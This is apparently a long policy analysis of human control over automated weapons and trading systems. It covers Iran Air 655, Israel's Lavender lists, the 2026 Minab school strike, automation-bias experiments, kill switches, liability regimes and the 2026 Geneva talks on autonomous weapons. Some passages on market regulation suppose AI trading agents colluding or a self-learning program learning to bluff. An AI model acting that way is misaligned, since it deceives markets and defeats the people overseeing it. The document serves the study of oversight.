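A commander who knows that a munition misidentifies buses as troop carriers can decide not to launch it. Many people who supervise machines have less control. To prevent harm, a supervisor needs enough time to decide, the relevant information, an understanding of how the machine works, the authority to refuse and a working way to stop it.

A supervisor who lacks one of these may be unable to use the others. During Knight Capital's 45-minute malfunction, senior staff had the authority to stop trading, but they did not understand the fault, and technicians made it worse when they tried to fix it. The Citigroup trader in 2022 could cancel the sale, but the screen showed a false value. Authority can also be weaker than it looks. If an analyst can approve a target with one click but has to justify each refusal to a superior, they will probably refuse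 less often than the evidence warrants.

Time is the easiest of the five to measure. Ten officers who each work eight hours a day have 80 hours between them. They can spend two hours on each target if software proposes 40 a day, but less than five minutes if it proposes 1,000. A faster machine can therefore reduce the officers' control without anyone deciding that it should, even if their screens and orders stay the same.

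### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who call for "meaningful human control" want people to keep enough understanding of a machine, and enough power over it, to be answerable for what it does. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate about weapons in 2013. Pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not count as meaningful control, but the phrase doesn't specify how much more a supervisor has to do.

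The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: what the machine does traces back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who is able to understand what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for it.

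Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a train's automatic brake could meet both. A weapon could fail both even if an officer has to approve every shot.

A trading desk selling shares for a pension fund has reason to get a good price and to avoid disrupting the market. A program that slows down when its own sales push the price down responds to both reasons. The sell program of May 2010 responded only to trading volume, so it failed the tracking condition even though its owners could have switched it off. To meet the tracing condition, someone has to understand what the program will do when buyers are scarce. The engineers who wrote it may know this but not know what the desk is selling today. The head of the desk knows about the sale but has seen only the program's past results.

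A missile battery should protect the people behind it and spare friendly aircraft. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado failed the tracking condition, because its software did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly. It is also doubtful that the system met the tracing condition, because its developers knew that it misclassified some tracks but its crews did not.

The definition is useful because it draws attention to design and training as well as to the person at the controls. But people disagree about which reasons are relevant, since a commander's reason to win quickly may conflict with a civilian's reason to want a slower attack. The two conditions also don't directly address how much time the supervisor has. An officer might understand the machine perfectly and accept responsibility for it, but have only ten seconds to decide. The supervisor's own situation therefore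 needs a separate check.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation that year, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had believed.

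| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, probably an F-14 fighter |

The mistaken identification probably began when an operator pointed the ship's signal reader at the airport in Bandar Abbas, which airliners and military aircraft used. He did not move it to follow the airliner as it flew away, so it apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Under pressure, the crew got this wrong.

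Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and firing, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. He acknowledged one officer's warning that the aircraft might be an airliner. He had the authority to hold fire and a system with accurate data, but the reports that reached him were wrong. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misinterpret what they saw as a threat. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), later investigations also blamed overwhelmed personnel.

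A rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal would have saved the passengers, although an enemy pilot could exploit it. A person's judgement therefore does not always make a weapon safer. Human error is only part of the explanation, however, because a display that showed the aircraft climbing might have helped the crew realise their mistake in time.

### Target lists in Gaza

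The crew of the Vincennes had to judge one aircraft, while software that recommends targets can give officers thousands of cases. Bo discusses two Israeli decision-support systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

*Lavender* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that the Lavender system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as potential targets, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

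If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants even by the army's own criteria. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could review the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At half an hour each, the review would take about nine years. Checking the target's sex would do little to correct the list. Even if a quarter of the people marked by mistake were women and officers found all of them, nearly 2,800 wrongly marked men would remain.

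The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because officers can use a database as a target list, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that every officer carried one out. But the officers were anonymous, the 20-second figure came from one of them, and outsiders have no records to check either account against.

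Bo argues that such systems have greater potential for error than autonomous weapons, because of their speed and scale and the tolerance of risk in their use. This is doubtful as a general claim, since an autonomous weapon that attacked everyone on the same list would make the same mistakes without even a brief check. Her argument is stronger if an army uses a list because an officer checks it, and would not trust a machine to act on that list alone.

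### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Many people immediately suspected the Maven Smart System, American targeting software made by Palantir.

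Maven combined radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor writes that Maven helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on the school.

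The evidence so far points mainly to outdated targeting data as the cause of the strike on the Iranian school. The military's investigation will probably blame this data, according to New York Times reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. KEYT reports that the Americans apparently believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that an official said the failures went back years and might involve several layers of mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the site as a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concludes that early speculation blaming AI was wrong.

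The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes, but no published official finding establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target or misidentified it.

A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, and called the school "clearly identifiable", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, and cited civil society groups that thought the most likely explanation was failures to verify the target (Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding also concerns verification, which people should do whether a colleague or a computer suggests the target.

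Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, including one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people. Such mistakes can happen without AI, but speed could make them more likely, because staff with more time are more likely to look for a recent photograph of the site. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing practice can make the same errors faster. But according to The Decoder, software could also automatically compare targets with public maps and flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

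Evidence on Maven's accuracy is old, and the software may have improved a good deal since it was collected. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after the software was introduced. This does not show that the software caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

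### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. It can lead a supervisor to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. In a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students with and without a computer that was supposed to alert them to problems (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

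In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so.

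Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a supervisor trust it too much. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew more about AI may also have differed from the others in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, who may identify aircraft very differently from a trained crew.

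Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people and then with 423.

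The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their judgement in most cases when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent after they heard the advice. A more humanlike robot gained only slightly more trust than a less humanlike one, so appearance explains little of the result.

Changing one's mind is not always irrational. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

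(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

Someone with that belief should switch. But if the robot is only guessing, the chance falls to 30 per cent, and switching is a mistake. A supervisor therefore needs to know how often the machine is right in similar conditions. Holbrook's participants did not know this, and an officer who receives a target from secret software may not know it either.

A newer experiment tested whether training solves the problem. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2025). One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent.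 The training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, though some of the gap may be because even a doctor who ignored every error would have had less help.

Supervision can help when the person knows something that the machine does not. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Armies and banks therefore cannot assume that having a person approve a machine's decisions will reduce mistakes, though they may still want one so that someone can explain the decision.

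### The nearest person takes the blame

A supervisor may get the blame for a mistake they could not realistically have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

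One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that only showed that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators received much of the early blame, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information. Bo cites similar findings from aviation, where pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took more control of the flight.

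The pattern has exceptions. Britain's regulators fined Citigroup itself for the 2022 sale. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Navy punished nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. An organisation that investigates itself may protect its operators as well as its machines from blame, leaving the victims' families with no one who accepts fault.

To test whether an operator is to blame, accident investigators ask whether another competent person with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the operator will do little to prevent the next accident. Most officers with 20 seconds to check each name would probably approve most names. But this does not excuse everyone who takes part, because an officer who knows that the check is worthless can object to the procedure even without time to assess each target.

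### When nobody can approve every action

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that it would probably be unrealistic to have a person check each step an AI agent takes. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

The speed of Knight's trading supports Breeden's point. A person who spends ten seconds on each order can approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and Knight's router made about that many trades in two seconds. Breeden was mostly describing a future problem, since trading firms still mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said that agents may need more sophisticated governance, but did not suggest giving up on supervision.

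People can instead set limits and review only the exceptions. A trading desk could let an agent place small orders by itself but require approval for any order above $1 million. This gives the supervisor time to review the orders that could do the most damage. However, an agent can still cause a large loss through many small orders unless the desk also limits their total.

This approach is harder to apply to weapons, because a single small strike can kill a family. Witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An army can propose fewer targets at a time or employ more people to check them. Both reduce the speed it bought the software for, but without either change, human approval may provide very little control.

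### Kill switches and market halts

If people cannot check every action, they need to be able to stop the machine when something goes wrong. Methods for doing this differ in what they stop and in how much harm happens before they take effect.

| Method | What it stops | How fast | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading firm's kill switch | The firm's new and waiting orders | Almost at once, after someone decides to use it | Completed trades |
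| A market-wide halt | Trading by everyone | Automatically, after a set fall in prices | Losses before the halt |
| Cutting an AI agent off from payments | New purchases and transfers | As fast as the payment company acts | Payments already made |
| An abort command to a missile or drone | That weapon | Within seconds, if the link works | Damage after impact |
| Suspending target-recommending software | New proposals | As fast as commanders give the order | Strikes already carried out |

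A kill switch helps only once someone notices the problem. If Knight had stopped its router after one minute, it would still have made about 90,000 trades. Assuming the losses built up evenly, it would have lost about $10 million instead of more than $460 million. The firm would also still have held the unwanted shares, whose price could keep falling.

Switching a program off can also cause harm. A firm that stops a program halfway through a hedge may be left with the risk that the hedge was supposed to remove. If many market makers use their kill switches at once, investors who need to sell may find no buyers. Firms therefore need a plan for the positions they will hold after a program stops.

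American share markets now pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, pause again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. On 6 May 2010 the index fell by as much as about 8.6 per cent, which would trigger a pause today but did not under the rules of the time.

A badly designed trading halt can make a fall in prices worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. Traders who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the narrow gap between the two limits probably encouraged traders to rush to sell.

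Breeden said that the Bank was exploring whether markets need similar halts for when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) considers a different method, in which payment companies cut off an agent's access to money. An agent that cannot pay can do little on a large scale. But the companies would have to know which accounts belong to agents, so the article also suggests compulsory registration, along with caps on what agents can spend.

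Stopping a weapon in flight usually requires a working link, and jamming may break the link when a supervisor needs it. Designers can add a limit that works without a link, such as making a munition fall harmlessly into an empty area if it finds no target within 20 minutes. This reduces the time in which the munition can make a mistake, but it doesn't help a supervisor correct one during those 20 minutes.

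Commanders can suspend the use of target-recommending software after a serious error and check the remaining targets. Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no American rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. The enemy can use a pause to move weapons or prepare an attack. But US forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, including more than 1,000 on the day of the Minab strike. Checking the remaining targets for outdated information after that strike would have been too late for the school, but it could have protected people living near the other 12,000 or so.

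## Who must answer in law, in markets and in war

Liability is the legal duty to pay, accept punishment or repair harm. It does not always depend on blame, so lawmakers can place it on whoever is best able to prevent future accidents. In financial markets, they have placed most of it on the firm that runs the program. In war, most of it falls on the state, though few courts can make a state pay.

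### What trading firms must do

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule. Until then, some American brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order from reaching the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must manage these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

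The SEC does not need to prove that anyone meant harm, or even that harm occurred. The controls must be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, so a broker without a working limit breaks the rule as soon as it connects to the exchange. Knight Capital was the first firm to pay a penalty under the rule.

The European Union regulates the life of the program more closely. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm must make sure that its trading systems can cope with heavy traffic, have suitable limits and do not send mistaken orders. It must tell its regulator that it uses trading algorithms, and the regulator can demand details of their strategies and limits. A technical standard, in force since 2018, turns these duties into steps:

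- Before launch, the firm tests the program away from the live market. A person whom senior management has designated must authorise the launch, and the program starts within preset limits, for example on the number of orders.
- During trading, automatic controls block orders with extreme prices or sizes. Staff monitor the program in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event.
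- For emergencies, the firm must have a working kill switch.
- Every year, the firm reviews its algorithms and tests its systems with twice the heaviest traffic of the past six months. If its busiest second had 10,000 messages, it would test with 20,000.

The firm must repeat the tests before any substantial update. This rule works for a program that engineers change a few times a year, but a self-learning algorithm may never have a substantial update, only many small changes that add up.

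Britain kept similar rules after it left the EU, and it also holds individuals responsible. Each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, provided it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify each year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

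This arrangement makes it harder to blame only the person nearest the machine. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier before a failed computer migration. But a manager who took reasonable steps is safe from such a fine, so if a well-tested program still learns to do something harmful, only the firm is likely to pay.

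### What regulators said about learning programs in 2026

In its April 2026 analysis, the AFM wrote that firms "remain fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems", including self-learning ones. It reported that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, takes the same view of firms' duties under MiFID II. A firm therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its program learned the behaviour on its own.

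The AFM also wants firms to be able to show that a program's safeguards still work after retraining, and to keep records of each version, retraining, change to the program's objective and human intervention. An investigator could use these records to find the retraining after which a program began to bluff, and to check whether anyone at the firm had noticed. This would help solve the problem of small changes that add up.

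The AFM set out these expectations in an exploratory study and did not present them as new law. It also thought supervisors should define clear standards of accountability before firms deploy AI trading agents on a large scale, which suggests it does not consider the present standards clear enough for agents.

Some harm may start outside any trading firm. The AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026) points out that one clever fake news report could in theory set off hundreds of algorithms within seconds, even if nobody placed a misleading order. The person who spread the report would be guilty of manipulation but might never be found. Whether the firms would also be at fault depends on whether their programs should have recognised the report as fake.

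The Bank of England is more concerned about many programs acting together. It published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November, and according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify price swings and make it harder to find buyers and sellers. The committee looked in particular at agents that respond to similar information or interact across firms. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall had warned two weeks earlier that trading agents might collude.

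Rules that apply to one firm at a time do not deal well with losses caused by the interaction between programs, which can be heavy even when every firm's program works properly, as in August 2007. Breeden said in June that AI trading agents might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The AFM asks whether regulators need further powers when interacting programs disrupt a market. Neither has yet proposed who should pay for the losses.

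### States, commanders and weapons reviews

Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If their conduct breaches an international obligation, the state must stop it and make full reparation. There is little difficulty in attributing the use of an autonomous weapon to the state, because soldiers launched it on the state's behalf.

A breach is harder to establish. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it does not forbid every mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its soldiers attack a civilian bus that they reasonably believe is a troop carrier. The same doubt arises if a munition passes careful tests and then hits a bus. A state may therefore escape liability by showing that it was careful.

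Individuals can face trial for war crimes. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are also criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is easier to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than that the commander intended it, so this doctrine might seem useful for autonomous weapons.

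Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot commit one. If a lieutenant deliberately sends munitions into a crowded market and a colonel ignores the reports, both can be guilty. But if the lieutenant honestly expected the munitions to hit trucks, the colonel has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however careless the colonel was. A prosecutor would have to show that the colonel had committed a crime directly, and would then face the dispute over whether recklessness is enough to convict.

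Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges a state to determine, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A reviewer might conclude that a munition is lawful against ships at sea but not against vehicles in a town. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to draft wording that presented safeguards such as these reviews as additional to states' legal obligations, since many states are already legally required to conduct them.

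States do not have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. If a weapon learns, a review of its software may not hold for the version that soldiers later install, a problem that European regulators also have with trading programs. At a preparatory meeting in September, France and the United States both listed the review of modified weapons among the issues that states had not settled, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

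The US Defense Department also has a directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them.

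Some systems need no such approval, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery would usually fall within this exception, despite the two shootdowns of 2003. The directive is an internal policy. The department can waive the approvals in an emergency or rewrite the directive, and a victim cannot sue anyone for ignoring it.

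### The two systems compared

| | Markets | War |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | The firm that runs the program; in Britain, senior managers too | The state; soldiers and commanders for crimes |
| Whether fault must be shown | Inadequate controls are enough for a penalty; serious crimes need intent | For states, lawyers disagree; for crimes, usually intent, though a commander may be guilty of failing to stop other people's crimes |
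| Who investigates | A regulator that can demand the firm's records | Usually the armed force that carried out the attack |
| Who compensates | The firm, if it agrees or a regulator or court orders it | The state, usually as a voluntary payment |
| What the public learns | Often a detailed official account | Often a summary, or nothing |

The investigator's independence may matter more than anything else in the table. The FCA could count the alerts Citigroup's staff received because it could demand the records. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon investigated its own forces, and a UN mission had to work without the targeting files. The SEC took 14 months to publish its order on Knight, and the FCA took two years over Citigroup, but once they had finished, any other firm could read what had gone wrong and check its own systems for the same fault.

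Compensation is patchy in both fields. British regulators pass most of the money from their fines to the Treasury, so Citigroup's fines did not compensate investors who had sold at low prices on the morning of its mistake. Those investors might have tried to sue, but the families of civilians who die in a war usually cannot, because a foreign state is immune in most courts and many states bar claims over combat in their own courts.

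Some families of the passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that had built the Aegis system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because US law bars claims arising from combat, and it extended that protection to the companies. The families received money only because Iran had brought a separate case at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled that case in 1996 without accepting legal liability. It agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others.

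### What states decided in Geneva

From 16 to 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

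The states arrived with more in common than before, because on 4 September a group of government experts had agreed on what Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The elements were not binding. According to the group's chair, they included a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on risk reduction and accountability.

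Reaching agreement had required large cuts to the text. One paragraph was removed because some states would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty. The chair explained that "should" would have been no better, because it risked weakening duties that states already had. Another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the exchange. A voluntary text can be worse than none, because if it merely recommends what the law already requires of armies, a government may later treat the requirement as optional.

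Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference launch negotiations on a binding protocol. In August, the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had renewed their call for binding rules and said the conference offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its count of 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes those states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so not all of them were equally committed.

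The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and in September its delegate had said that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for more restrictions, said the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. India did not oppose all rules, but it warned against stigmatising the technology and wanted the discussions to continue without haste.

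The states that made these legal and practical arguments also have an interest in the outcome. Advocacy groups told ABC News that Russia had done most of the obstructing (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The article also reports that Russia and the United States, as leading developers of such weapons, want fewer restrictions.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank behind closed doors.

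| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal status undecided |
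| 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and heard some of the details second-hand. But diplomats also told Reuters that they had spent hours that night on a few words. The verb mattered because states that agree to "negotiate" usually expect a treaty, while they can "elaborate" guidelines.

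The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only then whether it will bind them. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss have a point, since the group's previous mandate was to produce only a set of elements and its new one is to produce a whole instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, and nothing agreed in Geneva makes that less likely.

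Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those negotiations moved faster because no opponent had a veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving the subject elsewhere could deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main producers might still discourage other states from buying the weapons and set a standard that courts and allies would expect armies to meet.

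### Whether existing law is enough

The British government believes that "there is no gap in the application of IHL" (international humanitarian law) to autonomy in weapons. The statement appears in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a training tool made with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The ban on attacking civilians does not depend on the weapon, so it already covers machines not yet invented. A commander who sends a munition into a town knowing that it mistakes buses for troop carriers already breaks the duty to take precautions. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by today's technology might be out of date within a few years, and a government that ignores the present rules would probably ignore new ones.

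The same training tool uses an analogy from the military ethicist Deane Baker to explain who stays accountable. If a dog attacks someone, people hold its owner or handler accountable, although the dog acted by itself. Someone minding a neighbour's dog shares responsibility with the neighbour if the neighbour forgot to mention that the dog hates postmen. Similarly, a commander would share responsibility with a manufacturer that had concealed a known fault.

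The analogy is helpful, but it also weakens the British position, because the law of war lacks a rule that often applies to dogs. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even after taking every reasonable precaution. A state at war has no such duty to the family of a civilian killed by a carefully tested autonomous weapon.

The strongest argument on the other side is that users know too little at launch to make the judgement the law requires. An attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander launches a munition at noon to circle a road for nine hours and attack any armoured vehicle. The road is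 empty at noon, but at three o'clock a wedding party stops beside a parked troop carrier. The commander judged the road correctly at noon, but nobody has judged whether attacking the carrier at three would cause excessive harm to civilians.

Existing law implies that the commander should have limited the time or the area, but it does not specify by how much. One army may consider nine hours acceptable and another nine minutes. Austria argued in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Russia wants to let each state choose its own form of control, which would produce such differences. A treaty could set limits on time, area and kinds of target, or completely ban weapons that select people as targets.

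Experience in markets supports a more specific law. Fraud and manipulation were illegal long before computers traded shares, and one could have called those laws neutral about technology. They did not prevent Knight's accident, because nobody there was trying to cheat. Regulators added detailed duties on testing, limits and kill switches because a general ban on wrongdoing gives engineers little idea of what to build. But those duties worked only where firms complied with them, and Knight did not comply.

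The British are right that the basic rules of war apply to autonomous weapons, but that does not guarantee victims an explanation or compensation when those rules fail. A new treaty would not automatically provide these either. At the September meeting, France said that putting accountability into practice still needed work, and neither the agreed elements nor the November mandate creates an independent investigator or a fund for victims. A treaty that limited the weapons but left armies to investigate themselves would solve only part of the problem.

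### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon for preventable targeting mistakes after the Minab strike, has proposed a way to compensate victims when nobody has committed a crime. In 2016 she argued that states should pay for "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong for which someone must pay damages). She used the term for serious violations of humanitarian law, including those an autonomous weapon causes without any person's criminal intent. In 2022 she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful.

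States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 convention on space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if its engineers were careful. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Without having to prove negligence, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

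The wider version of Crootof's proposal has a practical advantage over a rule for autonomous weapons alone. Suppose soldiers would kill 20 civilians in a campaign and an autonomous weapon would kill five, all by honest mistake. The table compares what the state would pay at $500,000 per death.

| | Soldiers, 20 deaths | Autonomous weapon, 5 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| State pays only for deaths caused by machines | $0 | $2.5 million |
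| State pays for every civilian death | $10 million | $2.5 million |

The state saves money by choosing the deadlier method under the first rule and the safer method under the second. The second rule also removes the need to prove whether a person or a program selected the target, which investigators often cannot do.

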